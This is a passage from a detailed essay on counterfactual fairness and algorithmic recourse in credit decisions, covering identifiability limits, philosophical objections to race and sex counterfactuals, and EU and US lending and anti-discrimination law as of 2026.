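Counterfactual fairness depends on whether the protected attribute influences a feature, while improvement depends on whether the feature influences repayment, so a feature can meet one condition without meeting the other. The lender that approves sole traders with a bookkeeping certificate is using a feature that sex does not influence. But if the certificate predicts repayment only because careful people tend to get one, a rejected trader who takes the course gets approved without becoming more likely to repay. Under a rule that holds U fixed, raising income helps an applicant repay but doesn't help them get approved.

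König and colleagues prove that improvement leads to acceptance when the classifier is accurate. If an action gives someone a probability γ of a good outcome, and the classifier approves people whose predicted probability is above t, then

probability of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) ÷ (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is at least 0.9. The proof requires the classifier's average prediction after the action to equal the true probability of a good outcome. A counterfactually fair classifier leaves out the influence of A even where that influence helps predict repayment, so the guarantee does not hold for it in general.

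Suppose people repay whenever they earn at least 40. The bank's fair rule requires an income of 40 from the applicant and 50 from her twin. If the applicant earns 5 more, she becomes able to repay and the bank approves her. Her twin earns 45 and can already repay, but the bank rejects her. The bank can advise the twin to earn 5 more, which would get her approved but wouldn't make her a better borrower.

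A lender with a fair rule should therefore check that each recommended action would both lead to approval under the rule and make repayment more likely, and tell people when no action does both. Promising approval for actions that don't improve repayment would be, in the words of König and colleagues, a "binding commitment to misclassification". If the lender recommends those actions without promising approval, people could spend effort on changes that may not count under a new model.

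Someone who has suffered discrimination may not want advice. König and colleagues give the example of a person turned away from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. They suggest also telling the person that the model would have predicted a lower risk if they had come from another country. This comparison with a counterfactual twin gives the person grounds to contest the decision.

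### Advice over repeated decisions

People often face the same kind of decision more than once, and each result affects the next. In *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, Gumucio and Zhang (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and plan a series of changes for each person. Their system, SCARF, recommends changes in every round, within one budget for the whole population. They have in mind help such as training courses and career counselling, so the approach resembles the subsidies discussed earlier.

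SCARF combines four trained models. The first is the classifier, which does not use the protected attribute. The second simulates how people's features change from one round to the next, and the third works out the downstream effects of each recommended change. The fourth, a recurrent neural network, writes the plan. It learns to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the short-term gap, which is the difference between the groups' approval rates in each round;
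- the long-term gap, which is the distance between the groups' distributions of features;
- the amount by which people's predictions fall short of a favourable one.

Gumucio and Zhang call the last of these an improvement loss, but it depends on the classifier's prediction, so it measures what König and colleagues call acceptance.

SCARF was tested on simulated data and on the credit limits and two payment amounts from Taiwanese credit-card records. Only the first round of the Taiwanese data is real, and fixed rules generate the later rounds. Under these rules, a person who gets credit moves up after repaying or down after defaulting, and each group also drifts at its own rate regardless of the decisions.

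On the simulated data, a classifier trained to equalise approval rates kept them close in every round, but the groups' features quickly moved apart. SCARF narrowed the difference in features over time. Its approval rates were slightly less equal than that classifier's at first but nearly as equal by the end. The pattern on the Taiwanese data was similar, and larger budgets reduced the gaps in both features and approval rates. Over ten rounds of the simulated data, SCARF's average accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for a method that changes the classifier to give rejected people in each group the same chance of later approval. That difference is small compared with the second method's standard deviation of 0.04.

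Gumucio and Zhang also prove that spreading help over several rounds brings at least as much total benefit as saving it all for the last round. The proof assumes that extra help brings diminishing returns and that people's features stay the same if nobody helps them. The second assumption does not hold in their data, where both groups can drift without help.

None of SCARF's measures compares a person with their counterfactual twin, so they could all miss unfairness like that in the appraisal example. The single budget also doesn't show whose money and time are used. If a public programme pays for the courses, the disadvantaged group gets help to catch up. But if rejected people must use their own money and time, SCARF may close the gap by requiring the most from those who started furthest behind.

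## Can the counterfactuals behind both ideas be known, and do they make sense?

So far the bank has known the income equation, so it could work out what its applicant's counterfactual twin would earn and what a raise would do for her. A real lender has only records, and even unlimited records are consistent with several answers. A more basic objection to the twin is that "the same person, but of another race or sex" may not describe anyone.

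### Two models that fit the same records

Plečko and colleagues give an example with an action X, which a person either takes (1) or doesn't (0), and a score W. The classifier approves anyone who scores at least 1. The background variable U is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one model, W = X + U. In the other, W is U for people who don't act and 1 − U for people who do.

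Suppose someone hasn't acted and scores 0.5, so U = 0.5 in both models. If she acts, her score rises to 1.5 in the first model and she gets approved. In the second model, her score becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so her effort is wasted.

No ordinary data can reveal which model is right. U is as likely to be 0.5 as −0.5, so 1 + U and 1 − U have the same distribution, and people who act have the same spread of scores in both models. Even a randomised experiment wouldn't help, because half of the people told to act would reach 1 in both models. An experiment measures some people's scores with the action and other people's without it, so it can't show which two scores would belong to the same person.

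The same doubt applies to the bank's fair rule. If U has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, as before, the equation X = 40 + 10A + U produces exactly the same records as a mirrored one, in which people with A = 0 earn 40 + U and people with A = 1 earn 50 − U. The table shows what each of these invented equations implies.

| | Usual equation | Mirrored equation |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant's twin earns | 45 | 55 |
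| The fair rule's decision on the twin | rejects | approves |
| People whose twin gets a different decision under the fair rule | 0% | 100% |
| People whose twin gets a different decision under the blind rule | 34% | 66% |

The fair rule is either perfectly fair or unfair to everyone, and an auditor with every record the bank holds couldn't tell which.

A mirrored equation for income means that the people who earn least in one group would have earned most in the other. Perverse as that sounds, the appraisal example worked this way, because managers rewarded men for being outspoken and marked women down for it. Most workplaces probably fall somewhere in between, and the bank's records would fit those cases too.

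Lenders and researchers usually get a single answer by assuming that people keep their rank. The applicant, who is at the 31st percentile of one group, would then also be at the 31st percentile of the other. An equation that adds U to the other terms has this assumption built in. The assumption is often reasonable, but these records can't support it.

Plečko and colleagues note that if a person's background variables stay the same between applications, her record after acting effectively reveals the counterfactual behind recourse. A lender could therefore check its advice over time by following people who scored 0.5 and then acted, to see whether they ended up at 1.5 or at 0.5. Counterfactual fairness can't be checked this way and must rely on an assumed counterfactual, because no applicant can reapply having lived the same life in another group. Some protected attributes, such as nationality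 or religion, can change, but changing nationality doesn't undo the effects of the old one on someone's education and career.

### Bounds and probabilities

A lender without before-and-after records can still work out the range of answers consistent with the records it has. The bank's blind rule approves 50 per cent of people with A = 0 and 84 per cent of people with A = 1. No matter how the bank pairs people with twins, between 34 and 66 per cent of them will get a different decision from their twin. The usual and mirrored equations happen to give the two ends of this range.

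If group membership and income have no unmeasured common cause, these bounds prove that the blind rule is unfair without assuming a particular equation for income. They can't establish whether the fair rule is fair, because it approves half of each group, and the share of people whose twin gets a different decision could therefore be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

The answer is similar for recourse. In the example by Plečko and colleagues, acting would reverse the decision for between 41 and 59 per cent of the people who were rejected without acting. That might help a lender decide whether to offer the advice. But for the person who scored 0.5, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

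Karimi and colleagues, who proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, look for advice that will probably work. They assume that the lender knows which features influence which, and that no unmeasured common causes are at work. One of their methods uses a Gaussian process, which averages over many curves that could describe how one feature depends on others, giving more weight to those that fit the records well. This produces a range of outcomes for each person instead of a single prediction. The advice must then satisfy

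expected score after acting ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of that score

where 0.5 is the approval threshold and γ sets how cautious the lender wants to be.

The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates how the action would affect people who share the features that the action does not affect, and ignores the person's own values for features downstream of the action.

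Karimi and colleagues compared both with the simpler approach of fitting one equation per feature and treating it as correct. They used three small simulated models and a larger one of loan applications, with seven features such as income, savings and education. They wrote the true equations themselves, so they could check whether the advice worked. The table's loan results are for a logistic regression, and cost is the size of the change relative to each feature's range.

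| Source of the advice | Works, linear model | Works, nonlinear model | Works, U not simply added | Works, loans | Average cost, loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| One fitted straight line | 100% | 54% | 98% | 19% | 15.4 |
| One fitted curve | 90% | 91% | 70% | 41% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Effect on similar people | 89% | 98% | 100% | 94% | 23.7 |

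The advice that failed was probably close to working, even though the 19 per cent figure looks very bad. It required almost as much effort as the true equations did, and a small error is enough to make the least demanding successful action fail. Advice from the Gaussian process avoided this because it required about 14 per cent more effort than necessary.

That margin could matter for fairness, although Karimi and colleagues don't test this. A lender with few records from one group will be less certain about how an action changes its members' features. The formula then requires a larger margin for them than for people from a well-documented group.

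The Gaussian process also covers only part of what a lender doesn't know. It allows for many possible curves but always adds U to the curve. Fitted to the records from the two-model example, it would yield W = X + U and predict a score of 1.5 for the person. More data would narrow its uncertainty, but the prediction would still be wrong if the other model were true. The method based on similar people would give her a 50 per cent chance, which is correct for people in general under both models, but her own chance is either 0 or 100 per cent.

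### Is sex separate from its effects?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that a better model wouldn't make the counterfactual twin coherent, because it is a mistake to treat sex or race as one variable among others. Interventions make sense only if the model is modular, meaning that each mechanism can change while the others stay the same and every variable keeps its meaning.

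Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the problem with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ are part of what being Catholic is, though a causal diagram might draw them as effects of "Catholic". If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, a modular model implies that "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call the relation between a category and the features that make it up constitutive. A cause comes before its effect, as a thrown rock comes before a broken window, whereas the atoms in a water molecule don't come first and then bring the molecule about.

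They see sex in the same way. The usual diagram of the Berkeley admissions case has an arrow from sex to choice of department. In their phrase, "math is a male-y thing", and that association is part of what sex means in our society, so removing the arrow changes what the sex variable stands for.

In their main argument for this view, an admissions officer rejects applicants whose earlobes attach directly to the side of the head, because a childhood bully had earlobes like that. The decision is irrational and unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that worries people about sex or race. It would become so if society steered people with attached earlobes towards some careers and away from others. So the social patterns that causal diagrams list as effects of sex are the reason sex needs protection, and a test that isolates sex from those patterns leaves out the reason for testing it.

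The argument is stronger against path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness than against the original standard. Path-specific versions have to change sex while holding something like department choice fixed, which is the separation that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. The original standard changes A and everything that follows from it together, so the applicant's twin earns 45 whether lower pay is an effect of belonging to the applicant's group or part of belonging to it. The standard also changes only one person's group and leaves society as it is, whereas the thought experiment about Mass changes the habits of all Catholics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that it is easy to imagine a single Catholic who skips Mass, but they answer that researchers study individuals to learn about general causal relations, and that those relations connect things that aren't separate at the social level.

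Ordinary recourse largely avoids the problem of imagining a person in a different group, since a raise or a paid-off debt doesn't change which group someone belongs to. Individually fair recourse still has this problem because it compares how hard it is for a person to change the decision with how hard it would be for their counterfactual twin in another group.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the objection to explanations. They imagine a woman, Nora, who learns that she would have got a loan if her income had been $60,000 instead of $40,000, or if she had not been Latina. The first statement is clear enough, but assessing the second requires an account of what being Latina is, and they argue that the available theories of race don't provide a usable one. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is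 a social construct that makes sense only as part of resisting injustice, it arguably can't be varied separately from that purpose. If race is a biological trait, it would be easy to switch in a model, but that view of race is scientifically outdated.

The step about social constructs is weak. Kasirzadeh and Smart qualify it with "arguably", and people who think society created race often still say that someone would have fared better as a member of another race. Counterfactual fairness also keeps only a person's background variables the same, which is why the bank's applicant and her twin have different incomes. Kasirzadeh and Smart wrongly describe it as keeping everything about the person the same except race.

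Their other point is harder to answer. A counterfactual is true if it holds in the situations most similar to the actual one, and people can disagree about which those are. A causal model holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on race, but someone still has to decide what that includes. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore want designers to state their choices openly, including which theory of race they use, whom they consulted about it and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

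### How defenders reply

Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They hold, as Kasirzadeh and Smart report, that researchers can intervene on one aspect of race, such as how other people perceive it. Hiring experiments do something similar. In the best-known one, from 2004, researchers randomly assigned names to CVs and sent them to employers. CVs with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

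Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't agree on how to perceive race either. For a lender, the bigger problem is that this test detects much less than counterfactual fairness does. If only the bank's perception of the applicant changes, she still earns 35 thousand, so the blind rule rejects her both times and passes the test. To include the ten thousand that group membership adds to income, the test would have to change how everybody had perceived her throughout her life, which raises the original question again.

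Loftus (2024), who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, replies in *Position* that a complaint that the variable "race" doesn't measure anything well defined applies to every statistic that compares racial groups, so it would be selective to use it only against causal models. But Loftus accepts that the difficulty of manipulating race is a fair criticism of causal models in particular. Loftus's answer is to treat models as tools, which can be useful even when they are false, as classical mechanics is for steering a car.

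But nobody can check whether a lender has the right twin the way an engineer can check whether the car stays on the road. Loftus does say that users should treat untestable assumptions with caution and acknowledge them in every conclusion. For a bank, that would mean reporting that its rule is fair assuming people keep their rank.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, by comparing race to a colour. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is red, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade. Colour and shade belong in two models, one coarser than the other, and modularity has to hold only within each. Race can likewise be a coarse description of ancestry, appearance, name,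 schooling and social position. Changing someone's race then means changing enough of these for the coarse description to change.

This makes the counterfactual meaningful while accepting that society constructs race. But there are many ways to make the change. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a CV and replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically Black university, both change the race an employer is likely to infer, but they may affect the employer differently. Mossé and colleagues describe a test in which a male and a female actor with matching CVs both attend interviews in make-up and a skirt. Some would say this isolates gender, while others would say the actors should have dressed differently because norms about clothes are part of gender.

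Mossé and colleagues conclude that choosing the intervention is partly a moral judgement. The bank already faced this choice when it had to decide how much of the group difference in income to treat as legitimate.

### Asking a different question

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, which Loftus wrote with Lucius Bynum and Julia Stoyanovich, replaces the intervention on race or sex with a backtracking counterfactual. This kind of counterfactual leaves every equation in place and changes the background variables, to find what would explain a different outcome for someone as they actually are or could be.

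For the bank's applicant, an interventional counterfactual sets A to 1 and keeps U at −5, which gives a twin who earns 45. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps A at 0 and changes U to a value that would go with an approval. Under the fair rule, that is any U of at least 0, which means an income of at least 40.

A researcher using this method first decides which background variables a person could change and how likely each alternative is. In the simplest version, the changeable ones can take any value found in the population and the rest stay fixed. The researcher also chooses an opportunity set S, the changeable variables that seem to matter for opportunity. The new measures follow from these choices:

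- counterfactual opportunity is the distribution of S among the versions of a person, or of a group, that would get the other outcome;
- required effort is the distance between the current values of S and that distribution.

With an asterisk marking counterfactual values, a classifier gives two groups equal opportunity if, for each outcome y,

P(S* | Ŷ* = y, A = 0) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y, A = 1)

For individuals, the comparison is between one person's distribution and that of the whole population or the other group. Equal effort requires the same distance for each group.

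Bynum and colleagues illustrate this with an employer who doesn't give two groups equal opportunity. The employer offers a job to everyone in the majority group and to anyone else who is qualified. Qualifications follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and "qualified" means above 0. Among people who get offers, qualifications therefore average 0 in the majority and 0.80 in the minority.

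Required effort differs from the cost of recourse. It takes into account all the successful versions of a person, while ordinary recourse uses only the one that requires the least change. If effort is the average change across the successful versions, a minority applicant at −1 has a required effort of 1.80, although moving by just over 1 would win her the job.

### How a counterfactually fair predictor scores

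Bynum and colleagues ran simulations in which a company predicts job success from two qualifications and age is the protected attribute. When both qualifications were balanced across age groups, every model that avoided age and age-related circumstances gave individuals equal opportunity. When age-related circumstances influenced one of the qualifications and that qualification was in the opportunity set, no model gave equal opportunity, not even a random one.

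The results for required effort were less clear. Individuals generally needed more effort when the qualifications were unbalanced, but the group measure often showed the opposite. Changing an outcome was typically harder for one of the two age groups in both cases.

Bynum and colleagues also used a random sample of 5,000 students from the law-school records that Kusner and colleagues had analysed. They compared a random predictor, one that used every feature, one that left out race and sex, and a counterfactually fair one built from the parts of students' scores that race and sex don't explain. When the opportunity set contained only those unexplained parts, the counterfactually fair and random predictors gave equal opportunity. When they added the entrance-exam score itself to the set, none of the four predictors gave equal opportunity.

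For example, the bank's fair rule approves only people with a U of at least 0, whichever group they belong to, so opportunity is equal if S is U. But approved people earn at least 40 in one group and at least 50 in the other, so opportunity is unequal if S is income. Approving people by coin toss would also leave opportunity unequal if S is income, because the people approved still have their own group's incomes. Bynum and colleagues conclude that society must either change what produces such a difference or accept it and leave the feature out of the opportunity set.

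### The same footing, but a different demand

The new approach brings fairness and recourse closer together, because both now depend on which changes are open to a person and neither requires a twin. If U counts as something people can change, the approach also avoids the result that a fair classifier can leave them with nothing to change. Even a rule such as U ≥ 0 then gives the applicant something to aim for. In additive models such as the bank's, raising U by 5 is the same as a shift intervention that adds 5 to income.

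The problem of the two models also remains. With U as the opportunity set, the bank's fair rule passes under the usual income equation. It fails under the mirrored equation, because it approves people with a high U in one group and a low U in the other. An auditor can avoid this by putting only recorded features in the opportunity set and letting everything except A vary freely. The auditor then compares the recorded features of approved people across groups, and does the same for rejected people. This comparison needs no equations, but it no longer gives any information about a particular applicant.

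The approach replaces counterfactual fairness as a test of discrimination instead of repairing it. A woman can't use it to find out whether the bank would have approved her had she been a man. She can learn only what an approved version of herself would look like, and whether women have to change more than men do. A classifier can also pass either standard and fail the other. The counterfactually fair law-school predictor fails the new test if the exam score counts as opportunity. The classifier in the appraisal example treats every worker differently from their twin, but it passes if the opportunity set contains only appraisals, because in both groups it approves exactly the people with good ones. Adding outspokenness to the set would expose the difference in treatment, but an auditor would think to add it only if they already suspected what the managers were doing.

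## What does the law require of fair decisions and of advice?

There is no right to recourse in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act or American credit law, although technical papers often assume that the law already requires recourse. Barrainkua and colleagues write in their abstract that legislation "now mandates" actionable steps for people a classifier turns down, though in their introduction they more cautiously describe a right to recourse as "slowly emerging" in the GDPR and AI Act. As of December 2026, a lender in the United States must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, and a lender in the European Union must often give an explanation, but neither has to tell the applicant how to get approved.

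### Explanations in the European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

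In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the months before and after her own.

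The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand, so a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The judgment comes closest to recourse where it allows the Austrian court to accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, but it doesn't have to involve anything CK could change. The expert's examples of factors were date of birth, address and sex, so a true account might be that she would have passed had she been older. It would also describe only a past decision, with no guarantee about the next one.

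According to the court, the main purpose of the explanation is to help people contest decisions. This is recourse in the everyday sense, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) complain in *Explanation Hacking* that researchers use the word to mean something else. If CK shows that the company used the wrong data, she may get her contract without changing anything in her life.

The *EU AI Act* covers more decisions, including those that a person makes using a system's output. If such a decision significantly and adversely affects someone, Article 86 likewise gives them the right to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, including credit scoring, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

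The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change Article 86's start date of 2 August 2026. It postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

Even so, Article 86 may do little for rejected borrowers before then. The postponed part of the act includes the provision that classifies credit scoring as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its system is not yet high-risk in law. It also includes the duty to tell people that such a system played a part in their case. The act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption could let a bank keep an old scoring system and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

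Consumer borrowers also have rights under Directive 2023/2225, which requires member states to apply new consumer credit rules from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means, the borrower can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review. Where relevant, a lender that refuses credit must also refer the applicant to debt advisers. The directive doesn't require the lender to say what would get the applicant approved, though the advisers may well give useful advice.

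### Reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

These reasons can be of little use as advice. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The bank could therefore give its applicant only the reason "income", without telling her that she needed to earn 5 more.

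The commentary is stricter about honesty. A lender that uses a scoring system must name factors that it scored, and can't leave out a principal reason. It therefore can't give a more encouraging reason in place of one that nobody can change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed other parts of the regulation but not these duties.

Here is the central part of an invented notice that would meet them:

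> We cannot approve your application for a personal loan. The principal reasons for our decision are:
>
> - your bankruptcy in 2021
> - a loan that you did not repay in 2020
> - your previous application to us in 2024

If the lender's system relied mainly on these facts, every reason is true and specific, but the applicant can't change any of them. Some will eventually drop off her credit report, but she can't speed that up. A European lender could add that it would have approved her without the bankruptcy, which would help explain the decision but give her nothing she could act on.

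She also can't tell from the notice whether she has recourse. Earning more might outweigh the bankruptcy, or every combination of changes she could make might fail. The lender could find out using Kothari and colleagues' recourse verification method, but neither ECOA nor the GDPR requires it to.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

The bank's fair rule may be illegal under discrimination law. The rule X − 10A ≥ 40 requires an income of 40 from people with A = 0 and 50 from people with A = 1. Writing the rule as U ≥ 0 makes no legal difference, because the bank needs to know A to infer U.

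ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex, race and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. Treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics is called disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the US Supreme Court said that one can test whether sex caused a decision by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. For the bank, this would mean changing the applicant's group but leaving her income as it is, whereas counterfactual fairness lets her income change too.

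The two tests give opposite results for the bank's two rules. The table shows the share of people who would get a different decision under each test, assuming U again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

| What changes | Blind rule (X ≥ 40) | Fair rule (X − 10A ≥ 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Group only, with income held fixed | 0% | 34% |
| Group and the income that follows from it | 34% | 0% |

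Under the fair rule, someone with A = 1 who earns 45 could show that the bank would have approved her at the same salary if she had belonged to the other group. In an honest notice of refusal, the bank would probably have to list her group as a principal reason, which would prove her case.

The Supreme Court has rejected a defence similar to one the bank might offer, that it is only removing a real advantage. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true, but the law protected each woman as an individual. Congress has expressly banned different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests since 1991. Regulation B bars lenders from considering race or sex in credit decisions, with narrow exceptions, and generally from asking about them.

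One exception allows special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. A lender might once have used such a programme to set a lower cut-off for people with A = 0. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new rule stops for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies for these programmes. The proposed rule listed race, colour, national origin and sex.

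The EU's equality directives define direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow comparison with an imaginary person, who resembles a counterfactual twin. The bank could argue that two people who both earn 45 aren't in a comparable situation if group membership helped only one of them. For sex, the bank would have to contend with the 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment, in which the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers use accurate statistics to charge men and women different premiums.

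The directives let member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex or ethnic origin. A government scheme might therefore justify different cut-offs, but a bank acting alone would have a much weaker case. In employment cases, the Court of Justice has also rejected schemes that automatically prefer less qualified candidates from an under-represented sex.

A further obstacle is that Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions based on ethnic origin and other sensitive data unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The European Union's Omnibus allows more companies to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. One condition carried over from the original AI Act is that they delete the data once the bias has been corrected. This permission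 therefore suits an audit or a round of retraining better than a decision rule that requires every applicant's ethnicity.

Some other remedies are easier to defend. A classifier restricted to non-descendants of A applies one rule to everyone without requiring anyone's group membership. MISOB doesn't use protected attributes even in training. The penalties of Gupta and colleagues and of Boxer and Neill require group membership during training but can produce a single rule for all applicants. A single rule is safer than separate cut-offs, though a rejected applicant might still argue that the lender chose the model because of its effect on her group. But reserving places by group, as Bell and colleagues propose, carries much the same risk as the bank's fair rule.

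Discrimination law therefore pushes a lender that wants counterfactual fairness away from the rule X − 10A ≥ 40, which counts a raise in an applicant's favour, and towards using only non-descendants of A. Of the designs considered here, using only non-descendants is the most likely to leave rejected people with nothing they can change to get approved.

### Can the applicant challenge the blind rule?

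The blind rule approves 50 per cent of people with A = 0 and 84 per cent of people with A = 1. For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for such a disparity, even an unintended one, if it couldn't justify the practice that caused it. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the test in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau reasoned that the words "on the basis of" in ECOA don't refer to the effects of an action.

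Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington in May, include the National Fair Housing Alliance and two companies that test lending models for bias. They argue that the statute allows disparate-impact claims, so the bureau had no power to remove them. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

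For now, Regulation B gives the applicant no disparate-impact claim against the blind rule. She could still argue that ECOA itself allows one, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But ECOA protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes it down. She shouldn't expect much help from federal regulators either. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Home loans are different, because in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the separate Fair Housing Act.

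She would have a better chance in the EU, at least if the groups differed by sex or ethnic origin. Under the equality directives, a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the bank can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Income predicts repayment, so the bank has an obvious defence. That defence would be weaker if she could point to another rule that predicted repayment equally well and rejected fewer people from her group.

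### Should advice come first?

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should put understanding before recourse. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. The bank could truthfully say that it would have approved someone five to ten years younger, or that it would have approved the applicant with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. Only the second explanation suggests something the applicant could do, but it leaves out the main reason for the refusal.

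Knowing the hidden reason may help the applicant more than the advice. Regulation B forbids a scoring system from counting an age of 62 or over against anyone, so an American applicant who learned that age was the reason could have a legal claim. One who got only the advice might spend years paying off debt to satisfy an unlawful rule.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that advice shifts responsibility onto the person who receives it. They imagine a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer broke safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed fountains there. The comparison is unfair to a bank that has good grounds for a refusal, but an applicant who receives only advice can't tell whether her bank has such grounds.

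Their third worry is "explanation hacking". A refusal can have thousands of true counterfactual explanations, so a company can search for one that hides bias, or give different explanations to different audiences. They compare this to researchers trying one analysis after another until they get a publishable result. They urge researchers who develop explanation methods to preregister their assumptions and methods, and to stick to them even when an explanation doesn't fit the values of the person who receives it.

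The main reply, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh attribute to Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), is that recourse lets people plan their lives. Someone who knows that a bankruptcy ruled out a loan still doesn't know how to get one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer that knowing which options are closed also helps, because people can then stop pursuing them. They also consider the objection that people simply want actionable advice, and respond that a lender can offer it too, as long as the lender always explains the decision and calls the advice a recommendation.

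That concession removes much of the disagreement, because a lender rarely has to choose between the two. It also fits American law, which requires lenders to give their principal reasons but lets them decide whether to offer advice.

The main reason can be harder to find than their example suggests. For the earlier applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, savings contributed $125,000 of the $200,000 score. But part of those savings came from the salary, so the lender could defend naming either one as the main reason. A company can therefore be selective about reasons as well as advice. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they don't provide a method for identifying the central reasons.

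A correct reason can also leave out the unfairness that counterfactual fairness is meant to detect. Under the blind rule, the bank refuses its applicant because of her income, so "income" is a complete and honest answer. She can't learn from it that she would have earned 10 more in the other group. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would include social causes like this when they are central to a decision, but the bank would need to know the income equation to include them.
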